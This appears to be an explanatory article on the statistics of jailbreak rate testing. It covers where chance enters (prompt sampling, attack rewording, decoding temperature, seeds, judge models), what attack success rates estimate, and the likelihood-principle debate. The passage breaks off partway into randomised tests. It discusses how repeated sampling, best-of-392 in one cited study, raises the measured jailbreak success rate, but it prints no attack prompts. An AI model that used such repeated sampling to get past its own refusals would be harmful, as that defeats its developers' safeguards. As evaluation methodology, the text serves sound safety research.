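# How to treat random prompt sampling and random seeds in jailbreak rate tests

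## What a jailbreak rate test measures and where chance enters

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. To test how easily this happens, developers and outside researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, often reworked by an attack method, and a judge (a person or another model) decides which answers are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, though some tests report the share of attempts instead. People use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is more effective than another (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

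Nearly every jailbreak rate depends partly on chance, so a second run of the same test will often give a different number. Statisticians have long disagreed about how much the chance involved in collecting data should affect the conclusions once the data are in. This disagreement applies to jailbreak tests as much as to opinion polls.

For example, a tester has a pool of 1,000 harmful prompts but can run only 100. The tester draws 100 at random and sends each to the model once. A judge labels three of the answers harmful, so the attack success rate is 3% of requests.

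Once the tester has logged the prompts, the model's answers and the judge's rulings, the random draw of prompts can still help in estimating the pool's jailbreak rate. This is true even though the other prompts that might have been drawn have no bearing on how the model answered these 100. Suppose that the model always treats a given prompt the same way. The 3% result then establishes only that at least 3 prompts in the pool produce a harmful answer and at least 97 do not, so the pool's rate lies between 0.3% and 90.3%. Narrowing that range requires a reason to think that the 900 untested prompts resemble the 100 tested. The random draw is one such reason, and an assumed statistical model of the prompts is another.

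### One trial from prompt to label

A single trial has four steps. The tester picks a prompt, an attack may rewrite it, the model answers, and the judge labels the answer. Chance can enter at each step, and again when the tester analyses the labels.

The first step is to select prompts using a sampling design, the rule that sets each prompt's probability of entering the test. In the example, that probability is 1 in 10 for every prompt in the pool. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that the common public sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers then run as few as 40 or 50, in many cases with little or no explanation of how they chose them. Without that explanation, a given prompt's probability of entering the test is unknown. Other designs deliberately use unequal probabilities. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient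 Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, choose benchmark questions adaptively, using earlier models' results, and reach the same precision as uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries.

The attack may also add randomness. Some attacks choose rewordings of the prompt at random or have a second language model write them, so two runs on the same prompt can send different text to the target model. An attack that wraps every request in the same text adds no randomness.

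Then the model answers, and here chance is part of how the system works. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give the formula. If token v has score l(v), its probability is

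exp(l(v)/τ) / Σ exp(l(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u and τ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens; a high one spreads it out. As an illustration, suppose that only two tokens are in play, one that opens a refusal, with score 2, and one that opens a compliant answer, with score 0. At temperature 1 the model starts to comply 12% of the time, at temperature 0.5 about 2% of the time, and at temperature 2 about 27% of the time. Temperature zero stands for greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token and, in principle, always gives the same answer.

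Testers cannot always remove this source of chance by setting the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from its programming interface in the version dated 21 October 2026, and earlier versions return an error for any non-default value on Claude 4.7 and later models. Setting the temperature to zero is also not always wise. Longjohn and colleagues point out that most deployed systems sample their answers, so a test on deterministic output can miss behaviour that users will meet.

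Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, at least on a machine that the tester controls, but unlike lowering the temperature, it does not change the model's probabilities. Software takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. Seed 42 therefore produces one of the many answers that the model could have given, and seed 43 may produce another. With hosted models, even a fixed seed may not give the same output each time. In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" output for requests with the same seed and settings. Microsoft, which offers the same control in its cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the identifier of the server configuration both match.

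The judge is often a language model too, with its own temperature and seed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who study the judge's randomness separately from the attack's, give an example in which seven of ten answers are plainly harmful and the other three are borderline cases that the judge labels harmful half the time. One pass of the judge may give a success rate of 100% and another 70% on the same answers. Longjohn and colleagues treat the judge as deterministic, which is a fair simplification if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Such a judge can still be consistently wrong, which biases the rate but adds no randomness.

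Last, the tester may use random numbers in the analysis. Bootstrap intervals come from thousands of random resamples of the data, and many Bayesian calculations use simulated draws. The tester can make this noise as small as desired with enough computing time. A randomised test is different because its result depends on an added random number as well as the data, and more computing doesn't remove that dependence.

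These five sources (selection, attack, model, judge and analysis) also differ in what the tester can know about them. The tester sets the probabilities for prompt selection and for the analysis, and can store the random numbers used. With a hosted model, the tester can usually see only the answer, not the probabilities behind it, and has to make assumptions about the process that produced it.

### What the 3% is meant to estimate

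A count of three harmful answers in 100 describes only the answers in the log, but most readers of a test result want to know about more than those 100 answers. In statistics, the estimand is the quantity that a test is meant to measure, and the estimate is the number that the test happens to produce.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through what they call a probabilistic threat model, borrowing the idea of a threat model from computer security. It has three components. The success criterion s says which answers count as harmful for a given prompt. The goal distribution D says which harmful requests matter and how much weight each has. The conditions C cover the attacker's constraints, information and resources, and the attack method. For a test with one attempt per prompt, the estimand is then

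α = P[s(answer; prompt) = 1], with the prompt drawn from D.

The one-shot rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds on a prompt drawn from the prompt population. This population, also called the goal distribution, is the set or distribution of requests that the test should support a conclusion about.

The actual test uses a finite list of prompts in place of D and a judge in place of s. Chouldechova and colleagues treat s as an "oracle" that testers generally cannot consult. The attack success rate is the average of the judge's labels over the list. It can differ from α because of chance, judge errors, or a list that does not represent the population.

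Testers must also decide, based on the threat model, how to combine several attempts on the same prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. For the 89% figure, a prompt in effect counted as broken if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful. The 31% figure used a single answer per prompt. A prompt that yields a harmful answer only 1% of the time will do so at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two figures therefore estimate different quantities, a best-of-K rate (with K = 392) and a one-shot rate, and the gap between them cannot show which attack is stronger, even with confidence intervals.

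A poor list of prompts causes a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten "political activities" prompts in a published set of 160 prompts written to elicit violations of providers' usage policies. They found one prompt for which a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly harmless. A perfectly random sample from a pool like that gives a sound estimate of the jailbreak's success rate on the pool, but that rate doesn't measure how often the jailbreak elicits policy violations.

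### These 100 prompts, the pool, or future requests

Even with the criterion and the attack settled, a jailbreak rate of 3% can support narrow or broad conclusions, and which sources of chance matter depends on how broad the conclusion is.

| Conclusion about | What could make the true figure differ from 3% |
|---|---|
| The 100 answers in the log | Only the judge's labels |
| The same 100 prompts, put to the model again | New draws by the attack, the model and the judge |
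| The pool of 1,000 | Those new draws, and the 900 prompts that nobody ran |
| Future requests from users | All of this, and any difference between the pool and what people will ask |

The variance of the measured rate depends on whether the prompts are fixed or randomly sampled. If prompt i has probability θᵢ of yielding an answer that the judge labels harmful, and trials are independent, the variance for a fixed list of n prompts, each run once, is the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) divided by n². If the tester instead draws the prompts independently from a large population with one-shot rate p, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, which is larger on average because the prompts also vary.

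Two models could each give three harmful answers to 100 prompts for different reasons. Model A always fails on those three prompts and never on the other 97, while Model B has a 3% chance of failing on every prompt. If the conclusion is only about these 100 prompts, Model A's rate has no sampling error, while Model B's has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 1.7 percentage points. If the conclusion is about a large population of prompts, the standard error estimated from the data is 1.7 points for both. With one answer per prompt, the two logs look the same, so the tester can estimate the margin of error for the population but needs repeated answers to the same prompts to estimate it for these 100 alone.

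*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST used data from 22 language models. On one benchmark of hard science questions, the intervals for generalised accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, as the algebra predicts, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly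 wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

The pool of 1,000 lies between the two. Wu and colleagues treat benchmarks this way, with the full set of questions as the target and the uncertainty coming from having run only some of them. They call this finite-population inference. In the example, if each prompt's outcome is fixed, having run a tenth of the pool lowers the standard error only slightly, from 1.7 to about 1.6 points.

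Drawing conclusions about future requests is harder, because someone wrote or collected the 1,000 prompts in the pool rather than sampling them at random from such requests. Beyer and colleagues warn that real prompts need not come from the same distribution as benchmark data. Random selection can justify generalizing from 100 prompts to all 1,000, but any claim about what users will ask next year depends on judgement about how well the pool represents those requests.

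### Statistical terms for three successes in 100

The usual ways of expressing uncertainty here all assume that each trial independently produces a harmful label with probability p, so the number of harmful labels follows a binomial distribution. The binomial model is exact for independent draws from a very large prompt population and a close approximation for the pool of 1,000.

Under this model, for a fixed p, the probability of exactly three harmful labels in 100 trials is 161,700 × p³ × (1 − p)⁹⁷. After a test yields three harmful labels, that count is fixed, and the same formula, read as a function of p, is the likelihood function. It peaks at p = 3%, where the observed result has a probability of 0.227. At p = 10% the probability is 0.0059, so the data favour 3% over 10% by a factor of about 39. This factor compares how well the two values of p predict the data, and it is not the probability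 that either value is true.

A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a company will not release a model whose one-shot rate is 10% or more, and a test of 100 prompts gives three successes. If the rate were exactly 10%, the probability of three or fewer successes would be 0.008, so the result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the limit were 5%, the probability would be 0.26, and the result would be only weak evidence that the rate is below the limit. Both p-values include the probabilities of zero, one and two successes, which were not observed, while the likelihood function uses only the probability of exactly three.

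A confidence interval is a range that a procedure computes from the data, and its coverage is the share of hypothetical repetitions in which that range contains the true value. For 3 in 100, a standard 95% procedure, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 0.6% to 8.5%. The 95% means that over many repetitions at least 95% of the procedure's intervals would contain p, not that p has a 95% probability of lying between 0.6% and 8.5%. To calculate coverage, the tester must specify what changes in each repetition. A repetition could use a fresh draw of prompts, the same prompts with new seeds, or only a new pass by the judge. This choice determines which sources of chance the calculation includes, and the log alone is not enough to determine which choice is right.

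Bayesian methods give a probability for p itself. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about p before the test, and multiplies it by the likelihood function to get a posterior distribution. A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. If the prior treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, three successes in 100 give a 95% credible interval of 1.1% to 8.4% and a 99.3% probability that p is below 10%.

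That interval looks much like the confidence interval, but the agreement depends on where the prior is placed. Longjohn and colleagues give each prompt its own probability and its own prior, which is sensible for their tests because they collect many answers per prompt. With one answer per prompt, this approach can give a badly wrong estimate. If each of the 100 prompts has a separate uniform prior, the posterior mean of their average rate is 34%, because a single refusal lowers the estimate for that prompt only from 50% to about 33%.

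Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead if the test were repeated, so their inferences depend on results that did not occur and on the random steps that could have produced them. Likelihoodists measure evidence by how well rival values of p predict the observed data, as given by the likelihood function. Bayesians combine the same function with a prior.

People sometimes put the dispute as a question about which random steps are "admissible", meaning which steps are a legitimate basis for inference once the log is known. This is easily confused with the term's technical meaning in decision theory, where a rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every possible value of the unknown quantity and better for some. That requirement is weak. Under squared error, even a rule that always reports "3%" without running any test meets it, since no other rule can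 match it if the true rate is 3%.

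## The likelihood principle and the case for ignoring randomisation

The main argument for leaving random steps out of an analysis comes from the likelihood principle, the claim that, given a model, the likelihood function contains all the evidence in the data about the unknown quantity. Anyone who accepts it cannot treat p-values and coverage as measures of evidence, because both depend on results that did not occur. Few frequentists would accept the likelihood principle outright, but in 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that many of them already held, sufficiency and conditionality. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) defends Birnbaum's result at book length, and statisticians still disagree about it.

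### Sufficiency

Suppose that the log of 100 trials shows harmful answers at trials 12, 40 and 77. If the trials are independent and each produces a harmful answer with the same probability p, that exact sequence has probability p³(1 − p)⁹⁷. Every other sequence with three harmful answers has the same probability, so given that there are three, each of the 161,700 possible orders is equally likely, whatever p is. The order therefore adds no information about p. The number of harmful answers is a sufficient statistic, which means that, given that number, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data do not depend on p.

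According to the sufficiency principle, two outcomes of the same experiment provide the same evidence about the unknown quantity if they have the same value of a sufficient statistic. Testers rely on this principle whenever they reduce a test log to a count of jailbreaks.

The reduction depends on the model being right. If the three harmful answers came at trials 12, 13 and 14, a tester might suspect that the trials were not independent, perhaps because text from one conversation had leaked into the next. Sufficiency does not rule out checking for this. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, regards the principle as inapplicable, rather than violated, while the model is in doubt.

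George Barnard and Donald Fraser argued that a table of probabilities can leave out useful information about how the unknown quantity and the random error combine to produce a reading. Berger and Wolpert call this the most serious criticism of the sufficiency premise and admit that it is hard to answer. They add that the criticism does not affect some of the most controversial ideas related to the likelihood principle, such as the irrelevance of the stopping rule.

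### Conditionality and the coin-chosen sample size

The second premise goes back to an example that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. In Mayo's version, a fair coin decides which of two instruments will measure a quantity. One instrument's readings have a variance of 1, and the other's have a variance of a million. Suppose the hypothesis is that the true value is zero, and the reading is 3. Under that hypothesis, a reading at least that far from zero has probability 0.003 with the precise instrument and 0.998 with the crude one. Averaging over the coin flip gives a p-value of 0.50 whichever instrument was used. But the tester knows which instrument produced the reading, so the possibility of having sampled a different distribution "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation", in Cox's words, which Mayo quotes.

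The same problem can arise with sample sizes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a team tests 25 prompts or 2,500, and the true one-shot rate is 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 0.06 for the small test and 0.006 for the large one. Averaging the two variances and taking the square root gives 0.043. That figure is correct for the whole procedure, including the coin toss, but it understates the uncertainty of the small test and overstates that of the large one about sevenfold.

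According to the conditionality principle, when chance determines which of several experiments is performed, inference should use only the one actually performed. Here the sample size is an ancillary statistic, a part of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. The team learns nothing about the jailbreak rate from the coin toss that set the sample size at 2,500, but they do learn how precise their estimate will be.

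In an example from Berger and Wolpert that involves no coin toss, two readings each fall exactly one unit above or one unit below the true value, with equal probability. If the readings differ, the true value lies halfway between them, so the tester knows it for certain. If they agree, the tester always guesses that the true value is one unit below the shared reading. This procedure is right 75% of the time over many repetitions. But after seeing the readings, the tester knows whether the figure for this case is 100% or 50%, and Berger and Wolpert remark that reporting 75% "seems rather silly".

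Most statisticians already condition in this way without saying so. *Principles for Statistical Inference*, a chapter of lecture notes on the University of Bath's website, points out that sample size is often random, yet analysts treat it as known. A jailbreak tester who loses a few trials to server time-outs and divides by the number that remain does the same.

Some frequentists nevertheless reject the principle, and in certain settings they have good reason. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, describe a factory that regularly checks whether a production line has gone out of adjustment, using whichever of two instruments is free. The company wants to catch as many faults as possible with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that each instrument is used for half the checks, that a fault shifts the diameter of a part by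 0.1, and that the readings have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01. Allowing 5% false alarms on each instrument catches 63% of faults. Allowing 10% on the crude instrument and almost none on the precise one keeps the overall rate at 5% and catches 69%. The second policy violates conditionality because the threshold for one instrument depends on how the company uses the other.

A developer that runs the same release test on every new model version is in much the same position as the factory. But someone reading the report of a single test wants to know what these 25 or 2,500 prompts show about this model, and for that purpose the conditionality principle is hard to deny.

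### Birnbaum's theorem

The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Berger and Wolpert give two experiments, each with three possible outcomes, that test the same pair of hypotheses. For example, the experiments could be two audits that each grade a language model 1, 2 or 3 to test whether it is safe or unsafe.

| Grade | Audit A, if safe | Audit A, if unsafe | Audit B, if safe | Audit B, if unsafe |
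|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.803 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.171 |

Suppose a tester passes a model only if it gets grade 1. With audit A, the tester fails 10% of safe models and passes 9% of unsafe ones, while with audit B, the tester fails 74% of safe models and passes 2.6% of unsafe ones. A frequentist would therefore report grade 1 very differently depending on the audit. But with either audit, grade 1 is ten times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, so under the likelihood principle it is the same evidence in both cases.

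Birnbaum's argument gets from the two premises to that conclusion in five steps.

1. Imagine a mixture experiment. A random device selects audit A with probability 0.224 or audit B with probability 0.776, regardless of whether the model is safe, and the tester runs the selected audit. The outcome is a pair, such as "audit A, grade 1".
2. Work out the probabilities. If the model is safe, "audit A, grade 1" has probability 0.224 × 0.90 = 0.202, and "audit B, grade 1" has probability 0.776 × 0.26 = 0.202. If the model is unsafe, both have probability 0.0202.
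3. Apply sufficiency to the mixture. Since the two outcomes are equally probable under each hypothesis, a summary that merges them is still sufficient. They are therefore the same evidence.
4. Apply conditionality. "Audit A, grade 1" in the mixture is the same evidence as grade 1 from audit A run on its own. The same goes for audit B.
5. Put these together. Grade 1 from audit A is the same evidence as grade 1 from audit B.

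The general proof works the same way. If outcome x of one experiment is c times as probable as outcome y of another, for every value of the unknown quantity, the mixture selects the first experiment with probability 1/(1 + c) and the second with probability c/(1 + c). Here c is 0.90/0.26, or about 3.46. *Principles for Statistical Inference* uses these weights because they allow a very weak first premise, that two outcomes with identical probabilities under every hypothesis are the same evidence. Berger and Wolpert use a fair coin instead, which makes the two probabilities proportional rather than equal, so their proof needs sufficiency in its usual form.

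Nobody has to build the random device. The argument uses only the claim that, if someone had, the evidence would have been the same.

### Why the tester's random steps drop out

In a jailbreak test, let s be the set of prompts that the tester happens to draw, y the labels, and θ the unknown jailbreak rate. If the tester draws s with probability q(s), the probability of the whole log is

P(s, y | θ) = q(s) × P(y | s, θ).

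The first factor does not contain θ. When 100 prompts are drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, every possible set has the same probability q, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Multiplying the likelihoods of a 3% rate and a 10% rate by q leaves their ratio at 39. The coin flip that chose between 25 and 2,500 prompts multiplies every likelihood by one half, which also leaves their ratio unchanged. Any random step whose probabilities do not depend on the unknown rate cancels out of the ratio in the same way.

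The target model's own sampling stays in the likelihood, because the model's probabilities of complying or refusing are part of what the tester is trying to learn.

Bayesians reach the same result without Birnbaum's argument, because rescaling the posterior to sum to one removes any constant factor in the likelihood. In a 2014 discussion of Mayo's paper, Evans notes that for Bayesians with proper priors, a form of the likelihood principle follows from the principle of conditional probability, which Evans considers far more important. The result does not hold for default priors whose formula depends on the experiment, such as the Jeffreys prior.

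Ignoring the coin requires only conditionality, which is much weaker than the full likelihood principle. A frequentist can ignore the coin and still compute a p-value for the test of 25 prompts. The likelihood principle also rules out using results that the test could have produced but didn't, and most of the dispute is about this extra step.

### Error rates and data that did not occur

Besides the proof, Berger and Wolpert make the more basic objection that an error rate averages over data that did not occur, so it can be very misleading about the data that did.

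They give an experiment with three possible outcomes, which have probabilities of 0.9%, 0.1% and 99% under one hypothesis, H₀, and 0.1%, 98.9% and 1% under its rival, H₁. The tester rejects H₀ on outcome 1 or 2, so each kind of error has a probability of 1%. If outcome 1 occurs, the tester can truthfully report rejecting H₀ with a test that has a 1% error rate, even though that outcome is nine times as probable under H₀ as under H₁.

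One could object that the test is badly chosen and that the tester should reject H₀ only on outcome 2. Berger and Wolpert therefore change the probabilities of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 to 0.5%, 0.5% and 99% under H₀ and 0.51%, 98.49% and 1% under H₁. If the tester has to decide, it is now reasonable to reject H₀ on outcome 1 or 2. But outcome 1 is almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is hardly evidence against H₀, even though the test's advertised error rate is still 1%.

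A release rule for a language model can have the same defect. Suppose a company releases a model if at most four of 100 prompts succeed. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass with probability 2.4%, and that figure is the same whether the model tested produced four harmful answers or none. The likelihood ratio favouring a rate of 3% over 10%, however, is 11 after four successes and about 1,800 after none.

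Reporting a p-value instead helps, because it depends on the observed count. But the p-value also includes the probability of results that were not observed. For three successes and a limit of 10%, those results make up about a quarter of the p-value of 0.008.

A frequentist can handle some of these cases by conditioning on part of the data, such as whether the two readings agree. Berger and Wolpert reply that it is often unclear which part to use. In the experiment with three outcomes, no choice works, because dividing three outcomes into two groups always leaves one outcome alone in its group, where the error rate can only be zero or one. They also see no good reason to use the group the data fall in but ignore the exact data.

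Mayo answers that error rates describe more than long-run performance, because they also show whether a method would have been likely to alert the tester to a misleading interpretation in the case at hand. That is reasonable to want, particularly where a tester could have searched through many analyses. But it does not explain why a 1% error rate should reassure anyone who has seen outcome 1.

How much this matters in practice depends on the test. Berger and Wolpert acknowledge that most classical procedures work well much of the time, and the two kinds of interval for three successes in 100 were similar.

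### Mayo's objection to the proof

Mayo accepts sufficiency and conditionality but denies that they lead to the likelihood principle. She objects that the proof changes the meaning of "the evidence from the mixture" partway through.

For a frequentist, evidence depends on the sampling distribution, the probabilities of all the results the experiment could have given. The sufficiency step uses the distribution for the whole mixture. In the audit example, a tester who passes only grade 1 would fail about 60% of safe models and pass about 4% of unsafe ones, averaged over the random device. Those figures apply equally to a grade 1 from either audit. The conditionality step requires the tester to replace them with the figures for the audit that took place, which are 10% and 9% for audit A or 74% and 2.6% for audit B. The two grades were therefore equal as evidence only under the averages that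 conditionality rules out. Mayo concludes that the argument is either unsound or circular, and that a frequentist can accept both premises while treating the two grades as different evidence.

Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Mayo has replaced a premise. Birnbaum's conditionality principle is an equivalence, under which an outcome of the mixture and the same outcome of the audit on its own should lead to the same conclusion. Mayo's version is an instruction to condition and discard the mixture analysis. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and this instruction, but says this is irrelevant to Birnbaum's theorem. Bjørnstad, in another 2014 discussion of the paper, also thinks Mayo misread the proof, which does not make the evidence from a known result depend on an experiment that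 nobody performed.

In *Rejoinder*, Mayo (2014) insists that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, which includes the words "ignoring the over-all structure of the mixture experiment". She thinks Dawid overlooks the word "ignoring".

Peña and Berger trace the disagreement to the difference between a method's output, such as the p-value computed for an experiment, and the conclusion a person finally draws. Mayo applies sufficiency to the output and conditionality to the conclusion, so the likelihood principle does not follow. It does follow if both principles apply to the conclusion, as Birnbaum intended.

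The theorem is mathematically correct. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version for finite experiments and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. They also confirmed Evans's 2013 result that sufficiency is unnecessary if conditionality covers every ancillary statistic, not just the choice between experiments. A chain of four applications of conditionality then connects any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods.

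The proof assumes that if neighbouring results in such a chain provide the same evidence, then the results at the two ends do too. Evans argued that this assumption needs its own justification, because each link may be convincing while the two ends look very different to a frequentist. Peña and Berger think it is easily justified, because if each result leads to one definite conclusion, and neighbouring results lead to the same conclusion, then so do the two ends.

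A frequentist who conditions on the audit and keeps its error rates therefore violates sufficiency as Birnbaum stated it, because in the mixture they report "audit A, grade 1" and "audit B, grade 1" differently although a sufficient statistic merges them. Two earlier critics openly restricted the premises instead. John Kalbfleisch would not apply sufficiency to mixtures, and James Durbin allowed conditioning only on features that remain after reducing the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that is still sufficient. Dawid considers such moves logically sound but says they reek of "adhockery". Berger and Wolpert object that Durbin's rule can permit or forbid conditioning on the laboratory that ran an analysis depending on whether another laboratory, which did nothing, might have produced a matching result.

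These restrictions look artificial, but that doesn't show they are wrong. A frequentist can say that the label "audit A" matters because we need it to calculate the error rates. This won't persuade someone who doubts that error rates measure evidence, and the theorem doesn't show which of them is right.

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, disputes the conclusion rather than the proof. Vos argues that a likelihood function assigns a number to each probability distribution in a family, and that the parameter only labels the distribution. If two experiments have different families, their likelihood functions have different domains and so cannot be proportional. Treating them as the same because the labels match would be like treating fifty Canadian dollars as equal to fifty US dollars.

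Vos's objection would be strong if the parameter were merely a label, but Berger and Wolpert require θ to be the same real quantity in both experiments. A jailbreak rate meets that requirement because the probability that a given model answers a harmful request does not depend on how a tester decides to count. Even if Vos is right, conditionality directly justifies ignoring the coin flip that set the sample size.

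### Birnbaum's change of mind

Mayo's *Rejoinder* traces how Birnbaum himself gave up the likelihood principle within a few years. By 1968 he found it plausible only when the unknown quantity has two possible values, specified in advance. In 1970 he wrote that he had rejected the likelihood concept, along with the proposed ways of formalising prior information. In 1975 he called his own result "the monster of the likelihood axiom" and blamed it on stating conditionality as an unqualified equivalence.

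His reason was that likelihoods can mislead with high probability. This cannot happen often when the two rates are fixed in advance. If the true rate is 10%, the chance that the data will favour 3% over it by a factor of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee fails if the analyst can choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. After any test, someone can propose that the prompts that produced harmful answers always do and the others never do. That hypothesis gives the observed labels a probability of 1, while a uniform rate of 3% gives the exact sequence a probability of about 1.4 in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 700,000 to 1 in favour of the invented hypothesis, and a similar hypothesis would have had a higher likelihood than the uniform rate whatever the labels had been.

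Birnbaum came to think that a concept of evidence is acceptable only if applying it rarely yields strong evidence for a false hypothesis over a true one, and much more often yields strong evidence for the true one. He called this the confidence concept.

Bayesians answer the invented hypothesis by giving it a minute prior probability, because it specifies just one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of success and failure over 100 prompts. The likelihood principle is compatible with that answer but does not supply the prior. Birnbaum's worry is therefore a good reason not to judge hypotheses by likelihood ratios alone, especially hypotheses that someone chose after seeing the data, but it does not expose an error in his theorem. Anyone who rejects the theorem's conclusion must reject one of its premises, and Birnbaum rejected conditionality in the form he had given it.

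### When ancillary statistics disagree

Conditioning on an ancillary statistic causes trouble when an experiment has more than one. Peña and Berger discuss Evans's example, in which the unknown θ is either 1 or 2 and each outcome is a pair of numbers.

| Outcome | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

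The first number is 1 with probability 1/3 for both values of θ, and the second is 1 with probability 1/2 for both, so each number is ancillary. Suppose the outcome is (1, 1) and the tester estimates θ by the value that makes the outcome more probable, which is 1. If θ is 1, this method is right half the time among outcomes whose first number is 1, but only a third of the time among outcomes whose second number is 1. The tester has seen both numbers and has no obvious reason to prefer either rate.

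Peña and Berger know of no rule that picks the right ancillary statistic in every problem. This is a serious gap for frequentists who want to condition, but not for anyone who relies on the likelihood function, because the outcome favours θ = 1 by two to one whichever ancillary is chosen. Berger and Wolpert take such cases as a reason to condition on all the data. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes one less far-reaching option, a modified conditionality principle that does not lead to the likelihood principle.

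Jailbreak testers can avoid much of the problem by conditioning only on random steps that someone carried out, such as a coin toss or a draw of prompts. In 1975, Kalbfleisch proposed a similar distinction between ancillary statistics that are part of the experiment and those that exist only in the mathematics. Peña and Berger note that such restrictions do not always leave a single ancillary statistic to condition on. They do when a coin toss decides the sample size, because there is only one physical coin.

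### The model as a premise

All of these arguments take the statistical model as given. Berger and Wolpert attach several conditions to the likelihood principle. The unknown θ must include everything unknown that matters to the problem. θ must be the same quantity in any two experiments being compared. The choice of experiment must carry no information about θ. A jailbreak test can easily break this last condition. If a team runs 2,500 prompts instead of 25 only when an informal trial has looked worrying, the sample size is evidence about the jailbreak rate, and the tester should not ignore it.

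Critics often say that the principle is useless because no model is exactly right. Berger and Wolpert answer that the analyst can include doubts about the model in θ, letting it range over several models or even every possible distribution. The principle still holds, but the likelihood function can become much less informative about the quantity of interest. If every prompt in the pool of 1,000 may have its own fixed outcome, the likelihood given the 100 observed labels is the same for every pattern of outcomes among the other 900. Basu and Godambe raised this difficulty for surveys.

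### Three claims about randomisation

People who cite the likelihood principle against randomisation may mean that randomisation is useless in designing a test, that it is irrelevant to the analysis if the statistical model is correct, or that it is irrelevant to the analysis whatever the statistical model. The principle supports only the second claim.

The likelihood principle has no bearing on whether to randomise when planning a test, because it applies only once the data are in. Berger and Wolpert illustrate this with the two experiments presented above as audits. Audit A is much more likely to give useful information, so a tester who can choose should prefer it, even though a grade of 1 means the same thing from either audit. Similarly, if cost is not a constraint, a team should prefer 2,500 prompts to 25 before seeing any results.

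If the model is correct, the probability of drawing a particular set of prompts is a constant factor in the likelihood once the data are observed, so leaving it out doesn't change the inference. An analyst who accepts the likelihood principle can then ignore the draw.

If the statistical model may be wrong, how the prompts were chosen matters again. Suppose 900 prompts in the pool never succeed and 100 succeed 30% of the time, so the pool's rate is 3%. Two testers both wrongly assume that every prompt has the same rate. One draws 100 prompts at random and gets three successes. The other picks the 100 most alarming requests, which are the ones that can succeed, and gets 30. The second tester's likelihood function peaks at 30%, ten times the pool's true rate. It would look the same if those prompts had been drawn at random, so a reader who sees only the likelihood function has no reason to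 distrust the 30%, while knowing how the tester picked the prompts would provide one.

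## Tests and intervals that use an added random number

A random draw of prompts determines which of the model's answers the tester sees. In some statistical procedures, the tester also draws a random number after collecting all the data and lets it affect the conclusion, even though it has nothing to do with the model, the prompts or the judge. Statisticians rarely do this in practice, but the standard theory of hypothesis testing depends on it.

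### Why counts call for a random draw

Suppose a tester makes 20 independent attempts on a model and gets no harmful answers. The tester wants to know whether this rules out a success rate of 10% or more, using a test at the 5% level. Such a test must have at most a 5% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that the rate is 10% or more when that hypothesis is true. If the rate is exactly 10%, the chance of getting no harmful answers is 0.9²⁰ = 0.122, so a test that always rejected the hypothesis after this result would have an error rate of 12.2%. No other result from 20 attempts is stronger evidence of a low rate, so a plain 5% test based on a cut-off for the count can never reject the hypothesis.

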